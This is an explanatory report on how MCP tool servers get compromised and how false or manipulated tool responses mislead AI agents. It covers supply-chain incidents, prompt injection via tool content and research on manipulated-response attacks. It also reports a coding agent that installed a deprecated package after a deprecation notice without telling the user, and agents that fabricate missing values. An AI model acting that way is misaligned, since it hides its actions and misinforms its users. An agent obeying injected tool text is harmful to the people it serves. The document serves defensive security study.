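# Compromised tool servers and the detection of manipulated tool responses in AI agents

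## How agents get data from outside tool servers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps and chooses what to do at each step. The model can draw only on its training data and its context, which is the text it reads before it produces output. Neither contains today's price of a part or the number of seats left on a flight, so the agent has to fetch this information from another program. Developers wrap functions that fetch such data as tools. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, either on the same machine or over the internet.

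The company that runs an agent often controls neither the tool server nor the database behind it. A server may be malicious from the start, an attacker may hijack it, or its operator may alter it after the customer has approved it. In each case, the server can keep returning well-formed but false data, and agents usually act on the data they receive. Most methods for detecting false data compare what a server returns now with a record of what it returned when people had reason to trust it. These methods work on the messages that pass between agent and server, which this section describes first.

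### The agent loop and the three MCP roles

A company's purchasing agent might be told to reorder 200 valves from the cheapest supplier that has them in stock. The model determines that it needs current prices and writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, the tool is `get_price` and the argument is the product's SKU (stock-keeping unit, the code that identifies an item). The model cannot run anything itself, so the application around it sends the request to the supplier's tool server and places the reply, called the tool response, in the model's context. Based on the response, the model decides whether to query another supplier, place the order or ask a person. The loop then repeats, with the earlier responses still in the model's context.

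The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for communication between AI applications and outside tool servers. The MCP specification defines three roles. The host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is the program that offers the tools. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for sending named requests and their replies as JSON, a text format of named fields and values.

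In the Model Context Protocol architecture, a host creates one client for each server, and the full conversation stays with the host. The valve supplier's server should therefore see the SKU, but not the purchasing rule or the competing quotes. This isolation limits what a dishonest server learns but does much less to limit its influence, because its response normally enters the same context in which the model compares every other supplier's data.

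A server can run as a local process or as a remote service, which affects how well a customer can check it. A company that installs a package itself can keep a copy and reject changed versions. It cannot see the code of a remote server, which the operator can replace at any time. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, used publishers' declarations to count 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 12,004 (49.7%) existed only as hosted services, up from 42.6% thirty-nine days earlier, though Afsar notes that two counts do not establish a trend. Customers of these hosted servers can examine only the messages. Local servers are only partly better, since many local packages fetch their data from a remote source.

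### One exchange, from tool list to price

A client first requests the list of tools. The messages below use an invented supplier and omit the `_meta` block, which carries details such as the protocol version.

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with its tool definitions:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
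    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_price",
        "description": "Current unit price and stock status of one product",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "sku": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["sku"]
        },
        "outputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "sku": { "type": "string" },
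            "price": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
            "currency": { "type": "string" },
            "in_stock": { "type": "boolean" },
            "as_of": { "type": "string" },
            "request_id": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["sku", "price", "currency",
                       "in_stock", "as_of", "request_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
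    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The model reads the name, the description and the `inputSchema` to work out when and how to call the tool. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields and types an input or output may have. This `inputSchema` requires one text field, `sku`. The `outputSchema` requires six fields in the reply, among them a price that must be a number above zero. The model now calls the tool, and the client sends:

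```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_price",
    "arguments": { "sku": "VALVE-220" }
  }
}
```

The server returns the tool response:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "VALVE-220: 48.50 EUR, in stock" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
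      "sku": "VALVE-220",
      "price": 48.50,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "in_stock": true,
      "as_of": "2026-11-30T09:14:05Z",
      "request_id": "r-7f31c2"
    }
  }
}
```

The `as_of` field gives the time when the price applied, and `request_id` identifies the call. Both change from call to call even on an uncompromised server, while `sku` and `currency` should stay the same and `price` may change occasionally.

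The response carries the price twice, once as text in `content` and once as typed fields in `structuredContent`. The `outputSchema` applies only to the typed fields. According to the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap, a server developer cannot know which form a given client will show to the model. If the client shows only the text, a server could put 48.50 in the typed field and 58.50 in the text, and a monitor that validated the typed field would check a number the model never read.

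Many responses have no typed fields. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the source code of 22 popular servers, found that 18 sent only text and three sent both text and structured content. The remaining server's developers had written output schemas, but a wrapper removed them before anything reached the client. Ten of the 18 text-only servers converted their data to prose, markdown or similar formats, which leaves a monitor no clean fields to compare. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that all 1,856 tools it examined had an `inputSchema` but only 234, about one in eight, had an `outputSchema`, so the `get_price` tool is not typical.

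### What the protocol guarantees about definitions and responses

A server controls both the tool definitions, which the model reads before calling a tool, and the responses, which the model reads afterwards. An attacker can alter either one without changing the other.

The Model Context Protocol requires each tool definition to have a valid `inputSchema`, but the description is free text and the set of tools can change over time. A definition may also carry annotations, which are optional hints such as whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare a tool read-only "and delete your files anyway" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers seem to follow the formal rules. Afsar started a random sample of servers and found no fatal schema violation in any of the 2,766 tools they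 offered. This helps software that has to parse definitions, but a dishonest server would pass the same test.

For responses, the guarantee depends on the `outputSchema`. If a tool has one, the server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client should validate them. Suppose the supplier's real price is 48.50 euros and the server returns 58.50. The response passes validation because the price is a number above zero and the other five fields conform to the schema. If a competitor charges 52.00, the agent buys there and the company pays 700 euros too much for its 200 valves. A stricter schema could cap the price at 100 or restrict the currency to a short list, which would catch crude errors, but it could not check whether a price is the supplier's current one.

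*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 192 test cases in which a schema constrained the model's output. The output matched the schema, but values from material with no authority still filled the fields that trigger actions, and an unauthorized action followed in every case. An `outputSchema` constrains what a server returns rather than what the model writes, but it too checks only form.

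When a client connects to a remote server over HTTPS, the server's certificate shows that the client has reached whoever controls that domain name, and encryption prevents anyone on the route from reading the data or changing it unnoticed. If an attacker has taken over the server itself, however, the certificate is still valid and the attacker's false data arrives intact. The name and version that a server attaches to its results are weaker evidence than the certificate. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes them as self-reported and not verified by the protocol, and says implementations should not rely on them for security decisions.

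The front page of the MCP specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and it leaves consent, access control and data protection to host and server developers. Under the specification's rules on tools, clients should validate results before passing them to the model and should log tool use, but the rules give no way to check whether a valid result is true.

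Other agent protocols have the same gap. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another that lists its skills in a published "agent card". The first agent must then decide whether to trust both the card and the result.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol project released the current revision of its specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and is aiming to release the next on 30 March 2027. Several of the July changes affect anyone who wants to monitor a server.

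The revision removed sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with a handshake, and every later request carried an identifier that tied the client to one running copy of the server. According to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement, each request is now self-contained and any copy can answer it. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle like `basket_id`, and the model passes it back in later calls. This matters for monitoring because two calls a second apart may reach different machines. If an operator updates those machines one by one, an honest server can briefly give different answers to the same question. An attacker who controls one of several machines will show up in only some of the calls.

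A server's tool list should no longer vary by connection, though it may still depend on the caller's permissions and change over time. Servers should also return the tools in a fixed order. These rules help a monitor considerably, because a list it fetches with the agent's credentials should match the one the agent receives at the same moment, and a mismatch now breaches the specification. A hostile server can still break these rules, so the monitor has to compare the two lists.

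Clients can also cache tool lists. In the example, `ttlMs` is 300,000 milliseconds, so the client may treat the list as fresh for five minutes after receiving it. The `cacheScope` of `"public"` allows a shared gateway to store the list and serve it to any user. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* describes the time limit as a hint that does not stop the server from changing its tools sooner, so a client can act on a definition that the server has already replaced. The server also sets the time limit, and a long one discourages the client from requesting the list again. The caching rules cover lists and some other reads, but not the results of `tools/call`. The client can tell how old a price is only from the `as_of` field, which the same server fills in.

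Change notices now travel on a stream that the client has to request. Under the Model Context Protocol rules on subscriptions, the client sends `subscriptions/listen` with `toolsListChanged` set to true, and the server first acknowledges which kinds of notice it will send. When its tools change, the server should send this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed" }
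```

The notice makes any cached list out of date at once but does not describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and work out the difference itself. A client may also ignore the notice. In a forum request headed *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that its command-line program ignored such notices until the user restarted the session. More important for security, the notice comes from the same server that made the change. Although an honest operator will send it after a routine update, an attacker has every reason not to. No equivalent notice exists for a tool whose responses change character while its definition stays the same.

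The last relevant change lets tools use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, including alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. It also allows `structuredContent` to be any JSON value, where previously it had to be an object. Developers can now describe a response more exactly, for instance by requiring a restock date whenever `in_stock` is false. A monitor also has more to compare in richer schemas, and two schemas can be written differently but accept exactly the same data.

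### Snapshots, hashes, pinning and drift

The protocol does not guarantee that a server's data is correct, so a customer who wants assurance has to keep their own evidence. The basic form is a known-good snapshot, which is a stored copy of the server's definitions, or of its responses to chosen calls, from a time when the customer believed the server was trustworthy. If the server was already returning false data at that time, the customer will use that false data as the standard for later checks.

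Comparing long texts is slow, so monitors often compare hashes. A hash, or digest, is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from data. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 64 characters whether the input is one price or a whole catalogue. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a different one. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether the data changed, but not what changed or why, so it can't distinguish an extra space from a false price.

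Pinning means fixing a version or a hash in advance and refusing or flagging anything that differs. The purchasing company might approve `get_price`, store the hash of its definition, and, if the hash changes, block the tool until someone has reviewed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of pinning and a new review of the agent's permissions whenever a tool's version or schema hash changes.

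Drift is any departure from the snapshot or from a baseline, which is a statistical summary of past responses such as their usual range. The term covers both harmless changes, such as a supplier adding a delivery date to its replies, and malicious ones, such as an attacker editing a price. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also describes drift that pinning cannot catch, in which the program behind a tool starts to behave differently while the declared schema stays the same. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has not settled how to treat drift after approval, and its Security Interest Group lists among its topics whether such a change is a versioning matter, a reason for renewed approval or a security event.

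### False data and hidden instructions

Much of the writing on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attack works because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Model Context Protocol's post on annotations describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a calendar event. The attack needed only an agent with a calendar server and a tool for running code.

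A tool server can also attack in this way. The supplier's server might add a line to its response telling the agent to ignore other suppliers and order 500 valves. A filter that reads the response has some chance of noticing this command, because it doesn't belong in a price quotation. The server might instead change only the price, from 48.50 to 58.50, so that the response contains nothing but an ordinary quotation. The model would still do what its owner wants and follow the purchasing rule correctly, but it would reach the wrong decision because the price was false.

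The two attacks therefore need different defences. A model that refused every hidden instruction would still be vulnerable to the false price, because even a careful reading of the response would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires comparing the price with something outside the response, such as an earlier answer, a second source or the usual price range for that valve. This report is mainly about false data, and it discusses hidden instructions where checks on tool definitions or responses also catch them.

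## How a trusted tool server becomes compromised

A false price of 58.50 euros can enter at several points between the supplier's database and the purchasing agent. The server's author may write it into the code, an attacker may take over a library that the code uses, or someone with access to the database may edit the figure. The agent receives the same response in each case, but the entry point determines what other evidence exists. The customer can find a changed package on their own machine, but not an edited record in the supplier's database.

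### Who can change what

A publisher, which may be a company or a single volunteer, writes a tool server and releases it as a package, a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Most packages have dependencies, which are other people's libraries, and those have dependencies of their own. Users find servers through a registry or marketplace, then either install the package or connect to the operator's machine. Both kinds of server usually rely on an upstream data source, such as the supplier's price database.

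| Link | Who can change it | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The account holder, a buyer of the account, or a thief with its password or access token | The same account name |
| Package | Anyone who can publish a release from that account | A new version number, or nothing if the software updates itself |
| Dependencies | The maintainers of each library, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Usually nothing, because the server's own version number stays the same |
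| Registry or marketplace | Its operator, the publishers who submit listings, and anyone who takes over an address in a listing | The same listing |
| Remote host | The operator, its staff, its hosting provider, or an intruder | Nothing, unless the definitions or responses change noticeably |
| Upstream data source | Its owner and everyone with permission to write to it | Only the data |

The AI application does little to show users these changes. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four popular hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. When these hosts reconnect to a server, they fetch its latest tool definitions without validating them. In the simpler of two display styles, the user sees only the server's name, its connection status and an on/off switch.

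### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. On 15 September 2025, someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It let an agent send email through a customer's Postmark account. Postmark was not involved and had never published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub. The copy still listed a Postmark employee as its author.

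The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which the publisher released on 17 September according to The Hacker News, added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of outgoing messages. The publisher then received a copy of the mail that agents sent, including any invoices or password resets. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first version with the harmful code. Security researchers call this a rug pull, a change that makes a server harmful after users have approved it. Koi stresses how much developers had come to rely on the tool, but the release dates show only about two days between the first version and the harmful one.

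Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, the last release, and identifies the blind-copy line as the only notable difference from version 1.0.15. The definition of the `sendEmail` tool lists a recipient, a subject, a body and several optional fields, but no blind-copy field. After sending a message, the tool returned "Email sent successfully!" with the message's ID, recipient and subject, just as it would have without the added line. The server still reported its version as 1.0.0. A second tool, which sends email from templates, has no blind-copy line, so Koi's statement that the package copied every email is slightly too broad for that release.

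A monitor that compared the tool's definition and response with a known-good snapshot would have found nothing, because neither had changed. The attack was visible in the package's code, where Koi's scanning software flagged it, and in the customer's email logs, which both Snyk and Postmark advised users to check.

Published figures for the number of victims differ widely. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643. The two are compatible because the package was on npm for only about ten days. Koi assumed that 20% of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. It also assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* also reports 300 organisations but describes them as 20% of 15,000 users. Since 20% of 15,000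 is 3,000, the 15,000 is probably a slip for 1,500. The figure of 300 is a guess about usage and may well be too high, because the publisher released more than a dozen versions in three days and one user could have downloaded several.

The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail until someone removed them.

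### Why a pinned version did not pin the code

A user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the harmful line of code, but many users do not pin anything. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and reports that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. Even when a user pins the server's version, most of the code that runs may still be free to change.

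In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported a finding by James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight. A server on an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release and nobody had edited it. The server's own version number stayed the same, but 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software development kit.

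The explanation lies in how developers list dependencies. A package's manifest often gives a range of acceptable versions. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool* describes a Python project that accepts any patch release in the 8.0 series of a library from 8.0.1 onwards. A lock file instead records the exact version of every dependency, and good formats include the dependencies of dependencies. Some also record a hash of each file. For the valve supplier's server, the two kinds of entry might look like this, with an invented library:

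```text
manifest:    http-helper >= 2.1
lock file:   http-helper == 2.1.4    sha256: 9f2c...e07a
```

An installer that uses only the manifest may fetch version 2.1.4 on Monday and 2.2.0 on Thursday. With the lock file, it installs 2.1.4 on both days and rejects any file that doesn't match the hash recorded there.

The coding assistants on Corelight's workstation started their servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs a Python package in one step. One community server's project supplied a lock file with hashes, but `uvx` ignored it and used the declared dependencies. Whenever `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it chose about 60 packages afresh from PyPI, the main public registry for Python. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most launches reused a cached copy. Even so, the cache contained 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

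Help Net Security mentions no malicious code among these updates. Automatic updates can cause problems even without an attacker. A Lean community discussion (2025) describes an MCP server for the Lean proof checker that broke because `uvx` was updating its dependencies. The developer fixed it by requiring an exact version instead of a minimum one.

A widely used library is an efficient target for attackers because one harmful release can reach every server that depends on it. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish two harmful versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models and has 95 million downloads a month. In one version, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, so a user only had to install the package. API Evangelist's *Week of June 7* (2026)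 reports that the security company Socket counted 37 malicious PyPI files in a campaign aimed specifically at MCP developers, and that the attackers soon added 23 more.

TeamPCP also showed that attackers can change the code behind some pinned versions. The group did this to 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy, a popular security scanner. A version tag is a label that anyone with sufficient access to the repository can attach to different code, so users who had pinned a tag received the attackers' code under a version they had already chosen. Pinning a commit hash is safer because Git computes the hash from the code.

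Harmful releases may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes them. A server rebuilt every two days will miss many of them, but each rebuild could install one, and the customer doesn't control when rebuilds happen. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them pulls dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each install or image build. The 35 came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so this proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general.

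Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching the installed copy directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, they started 457 times in total, and their installed packages always matched the list from installation day.

A frozen server also misses security fixes. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive. Someone has to watch for newly discovered flaws and rebuild the lock file when one matters. Lagermann's own servers are reviewed for vulnerabilities every night and, if necessary, updated the next morning.

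A waiting period is a middle course between freezing versions and updating constantly. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends a private mirror that holds back new versions for 24 to 72 hours, by which time most malicious releases have disappeared. The wait also delays urgent fixes unless someone makes an exception. Checking where a release came from is a weaker safeguard, because malware can carry valid provenance markers. IT Brew describes a May 2026 attack where this happened, in which one stolen publishing token led to 633 malicious package versions on npm.

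### Registries, marketplaces and abandoned packages

Many registries do not store the servers they list. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. Four of the registries only linked to code hosted elsewhere, and more than 99% of the servers they listed were on GitHub. Such a listing can outlast the account it links to. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and Li and Gao found 212 listings that linked to old account names anyone could register. Another 304 depended on GitHub's redirect from an account's old name to its new one, which ends if someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository. In either case, a user who followed the familiar link would get an attacker's code.

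Some publishers had also exposed their own credentials. Among 5,659 configuration examples on the registry mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Such a token can let its holder rewrite the publisher's repositories. All these counts are of opportunities for attack, and Li and Gao do not claim that attackers had used them.

Marketplaces could catch some malicious servers by reviewing submissions, but few seem to do so. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, from April 2026, reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test listing. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, so the outcome at the remaining marketplace is unclear. These results do not show how many people would have installed the server. A review at submission would also not have been enough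 to stop `postmark-mcp`, because its first fifteen versions contained nothing harmful.

The official MCP Registry checks whether publishers own what they list, but this check has also failed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, registry versions before 1.7.9 skipped the ownership check on a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) if the service storing the image rejected the registry's request for exceeding a rate limit. A publisher could then list an image that belonged to someone else. GCVE's *OCI ownership validation skips label-match check* rates the flaw as low severity.

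Attackers can also distribute malicious versions of established products. According to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users. The code collected information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor.

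When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a GitHub server, the agent may have to choose the package itself, and it may choose one that its maintainers have abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research by Glow Labs on transcripts of real coding sessions. In 98% of the sessions in which a deprecated server came up, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers, because the researchers looked only at sessions in which one came up.

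Download figures suggest the practice is common. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, although automated systems can download a package many times. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in these servers, one of which lets an attacker run any command on the user's machine. It knew of no exploitation. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it. In one session the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

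### Approvals that do not expire

A host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. The official MCP development kits run this command even if no server starts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* explains. If an application lets outsiders influence the configuration, they can run their own commands. This is OX Security's main criticism, which is separate from its marketplace test. The company estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable and asked Anthropic to restrict which commands the kits would run.

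Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user can "approve or deny the change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with this way of starting servers, but still held developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security objected that no one could expect tens of thousands of developers to each find and fix the same problem. Kevin Curran of Ulster University told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap", but Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considered the technical finding narrower than the headline suggested.

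Anthropic's argument depends on the host asking the user again whenever the command changes. Cursor had earlier failed to do this, a flaw that Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) named MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server in a project's configuration file, but it attached the approval to the server's name. An attacker could add a harmless entry to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command behind the name. Cursor then ran the new command without asking again each time the colleague opened the project.

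According to GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or the file on the victim's machine, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation in August 2025. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix thirteen days later. Since version 1.3, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt.

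With the fix, the approval covers the exact text of the configuration but not all the code that runs. A configuration that tells the launcher to run the latest version of `postmark-mcp` stays the same when version 1.0.16 replaces 1.0.15. On Corelight's workstation, 23 packages changed while the configuration did not. A remote server's configuration contains little more than a web address, and the operator can replace everything behind that address without triggering an approval prompt.

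### Where false data can enter

Anyone who controls a server's code can change its responses. That includes the publisher, the maintainers of the server's dependencies, and anyone who takes over its registry listing or repository. On a local server, however, malicious code can usually also read files and credentials on the user's machine, and an attacker can profit from those sooner than from a false valve price. The flaws in Cursor and in the deprecated servers mainly permit code execution. An intruder could use that access to replace the real server with one that returns false responses, but this would take an additional step.

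A remote server's code does not run on the customer's machine, so complete control of the responses is a larger part of what an attacker gains by taking it over. The attacker also gets the arguments of each call and any credentials the customer has supplied. Some registries, including mcp.so and MCP Store, also host servers for publishers, so the same operator controls both the listing and the running code. An outsider may be able to break in through an ordinary programming error. Li and Gao's scanner identified 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities among servers from the four index registries, although this count does not separate local from remote servers.

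An attacker may also interfere with the connection to the server. API Evangelist mentions a demonstration in which Mitiga Labs hijacked Claude Code's MCP traffic and stole access tokens. An attacker who hijacks traffic this way might also be able to alter responses, even if the server and its data are sound.

An attacker who controls only the upstream data source can do little except insert false data and hidden instructions. Maloyan and Namiot's analysis covers this case with an attacker who can plant content in the web pages and documents that servers retrieve. If someone edits the valve price in the supplier's database, the server will return the false price even though its code, tool definitions and certificate are unchanged. Maloyan and Namiot point out that MCP messages have no integrity check of their own, and they propose that servers authenticate each message cryptographically. This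 would expose tampering between server and client, but not a false price read from the database, because the server would authenticate that message correctly.

The real attacks described above stole email or credentials, or tried to open a backdoor. The published accounts do not report that any server deliberately gave an agent false data. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because researchers are much more likely to find theft and backdoors. They can download a public package and read the line that copies email, but they cannot read the code of a remote server that raises a price for one customer, and that customer may not notice the change.

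## How false tool data changes an agent's decisions

There is no published case of a server deliberately giving an agent false data, so the evidence on its effects comes from experiments in which researchers falsify tool responses and record what the agent does next. The agents usually act on the false data, often even when the model would have answered correctly without the tool.

### From a false price to a purchase order

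In the valve example, the false price of 58.50 euros instead of 48.50 enters the model's context beside a quotation from a second supplier, and the model reads something like this:

```text
Supplier A   VALVE-220: 58.50 EUR, in stock
Supplier B   VALVE-220: 52.00 EUR, in stock
```

The model calls supplier B's ordering tool, supplier B confirms the order, and the agent reports that it bought at the lowest price. The company pays the extra 700 euros without knowing it.

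Ordinary checks raise no error, because the response passes validation, the order goes through, and the log matches the agent's report. The company also never receives an invoice from supplier A, so nobody has a reason to look up its real price. A falsely low price would be easier to discover, because the invoice would be higher than the quoted price.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents depend heavily on explicit errors. The study tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, and most runs contained one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20 to 60% too high or too low. The false valve price is 21% too high, so it would fall in this range.

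Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without a fault. A wrong value therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, and overall task scores stayed within their normal variation between runs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of faulty tool data, calls this kind of failure "silent ingestion" and describes the agent as accepting the bad data on first contact, before it has retried anything or lost track of its goal.

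Most defences for agents target a different problem. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, point out that these defences usually assume trustworthy tools and try to stop hidden instructions. CaMeL, for example, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text in a tool response cannot add a step. It does nothing about data that distorts the model's assessment. Qu and colleagues propose a separate requirement for this, which they call judgment integrity. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision for a request q and data d, then adding irrelevant material δ must not change it:

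J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

One example is a shopping agent that makes a poor purchase because someone has planted misleading product reviews. But the formula doesn't fit a false price well, because price is relevant to the purchase. A careful human buyer with the same two quotations would also choose supplier B.

### Nine ways to manipulate a response

A false number is only one of the things a compromised server can return. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, describe nine kinds of manipulated response and test them with a server that is honest at first and then turns. The server counts the agent's calls and changes its behaviour at call number N:

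```text
response to call t  =  r(t)       if t < N    (honest phase)
                       A(r(t))    if t >= N   (manipulated phase)
```

Here r(t) is the honest response and A is the attacker's alteration. Only the count triggers the alteration, so no keyword in a request reveals the attack. The attacker controls this one server but cannot alter the user's instructions, the agent's system prompt or messages from other servers. The tool definitions stay the same, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

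The table shows the nine variants adapted to the valve supplier. The last column gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the six models that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested without a defence.

| Family | Variant | Example | Attacker's aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Stateful service denial | A search for valves returns an empty list | Disruption | 94.3–100% |
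| Missing data | Dependency hijack | The catalogue stops halfway, as if the database had failed | Disruption | 27.5–90.0% |
| Missing data | Verification metadata omission | A customer record arrives without its privacy flag | Disruption and theft | 75.0–100% |
| Missing data | Partial authorization failure | A contract price arrives without its confidentiality terms | Disruption and theft | 70.0–100% |
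| Falsified content | Semantic reversal | `in_stock` is false instead of true | Disruption | 67.5–100% |
| Falsified content | Entity spoofing | The response gives the real price of a different valve | Disruption | 79.5–94.6% |
| Falsified content | Continuous feature drift | The price rises slightly with every call | Disruption | 68.6–85.7% |
| Widened scope | Tool scope escalation | The response asks for the user's login keys | Theft | 5.3–11.4% |
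| Widened scope | Cross-tool lateral movement | Several responses each ask for part of a password | Theft | 0.0–54.8% |

A strict schema can stop some missing-data attacks. The `outputSchema` of `get_price` requires a price, so a response without one would fail validation. A search tool that returns a list is easier to abuse because an empty list is usually valid. Withholding information can also cause a leak. If the server removes the flag that marks a field as private, the agent may include that field in its answer though no one told it to.

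When a tool response is missing data, the agent may also make up the missing information. In the tests reported in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response indicated the failure, and a hostile server can omit that indication.

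The single false price of 58.50 is an example of semantic reversal, which covers altered numbers as well as reversed meanings. In entity spoofing, the server may change the agent's argument before querying the database, which then returns genuine data for the wrong item. The agent might receive the price of a similar valve, which would look normal. Continuous drift is also hard to notice, because each step from 48.50 to 48.90 to 49.40 is too small to stand out.

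### Results against undefended agents

Rostamzadeh and colleagues used 360 tasks, ten for each variant in each of four domains: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repository management. GPT-4o generated the tasks, which all required several tool calls. A session counted only if the agent called the targeted tool after the change and received the manipulated response. An attack counted as successful if the final answer contained the attacker's value, and as failed if the agent answered correctly or explicitly reported the manipulation.

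The mean attack success rate was 69.5%. GPT-5 was the most resistant model, at 60.2%, and GPT-4.1 was the least resistant, at 74.1%, with o4-mini, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 Flash between them. Three of the six models date from 2025, and the three newer ones were no more resistant than GPT-5.

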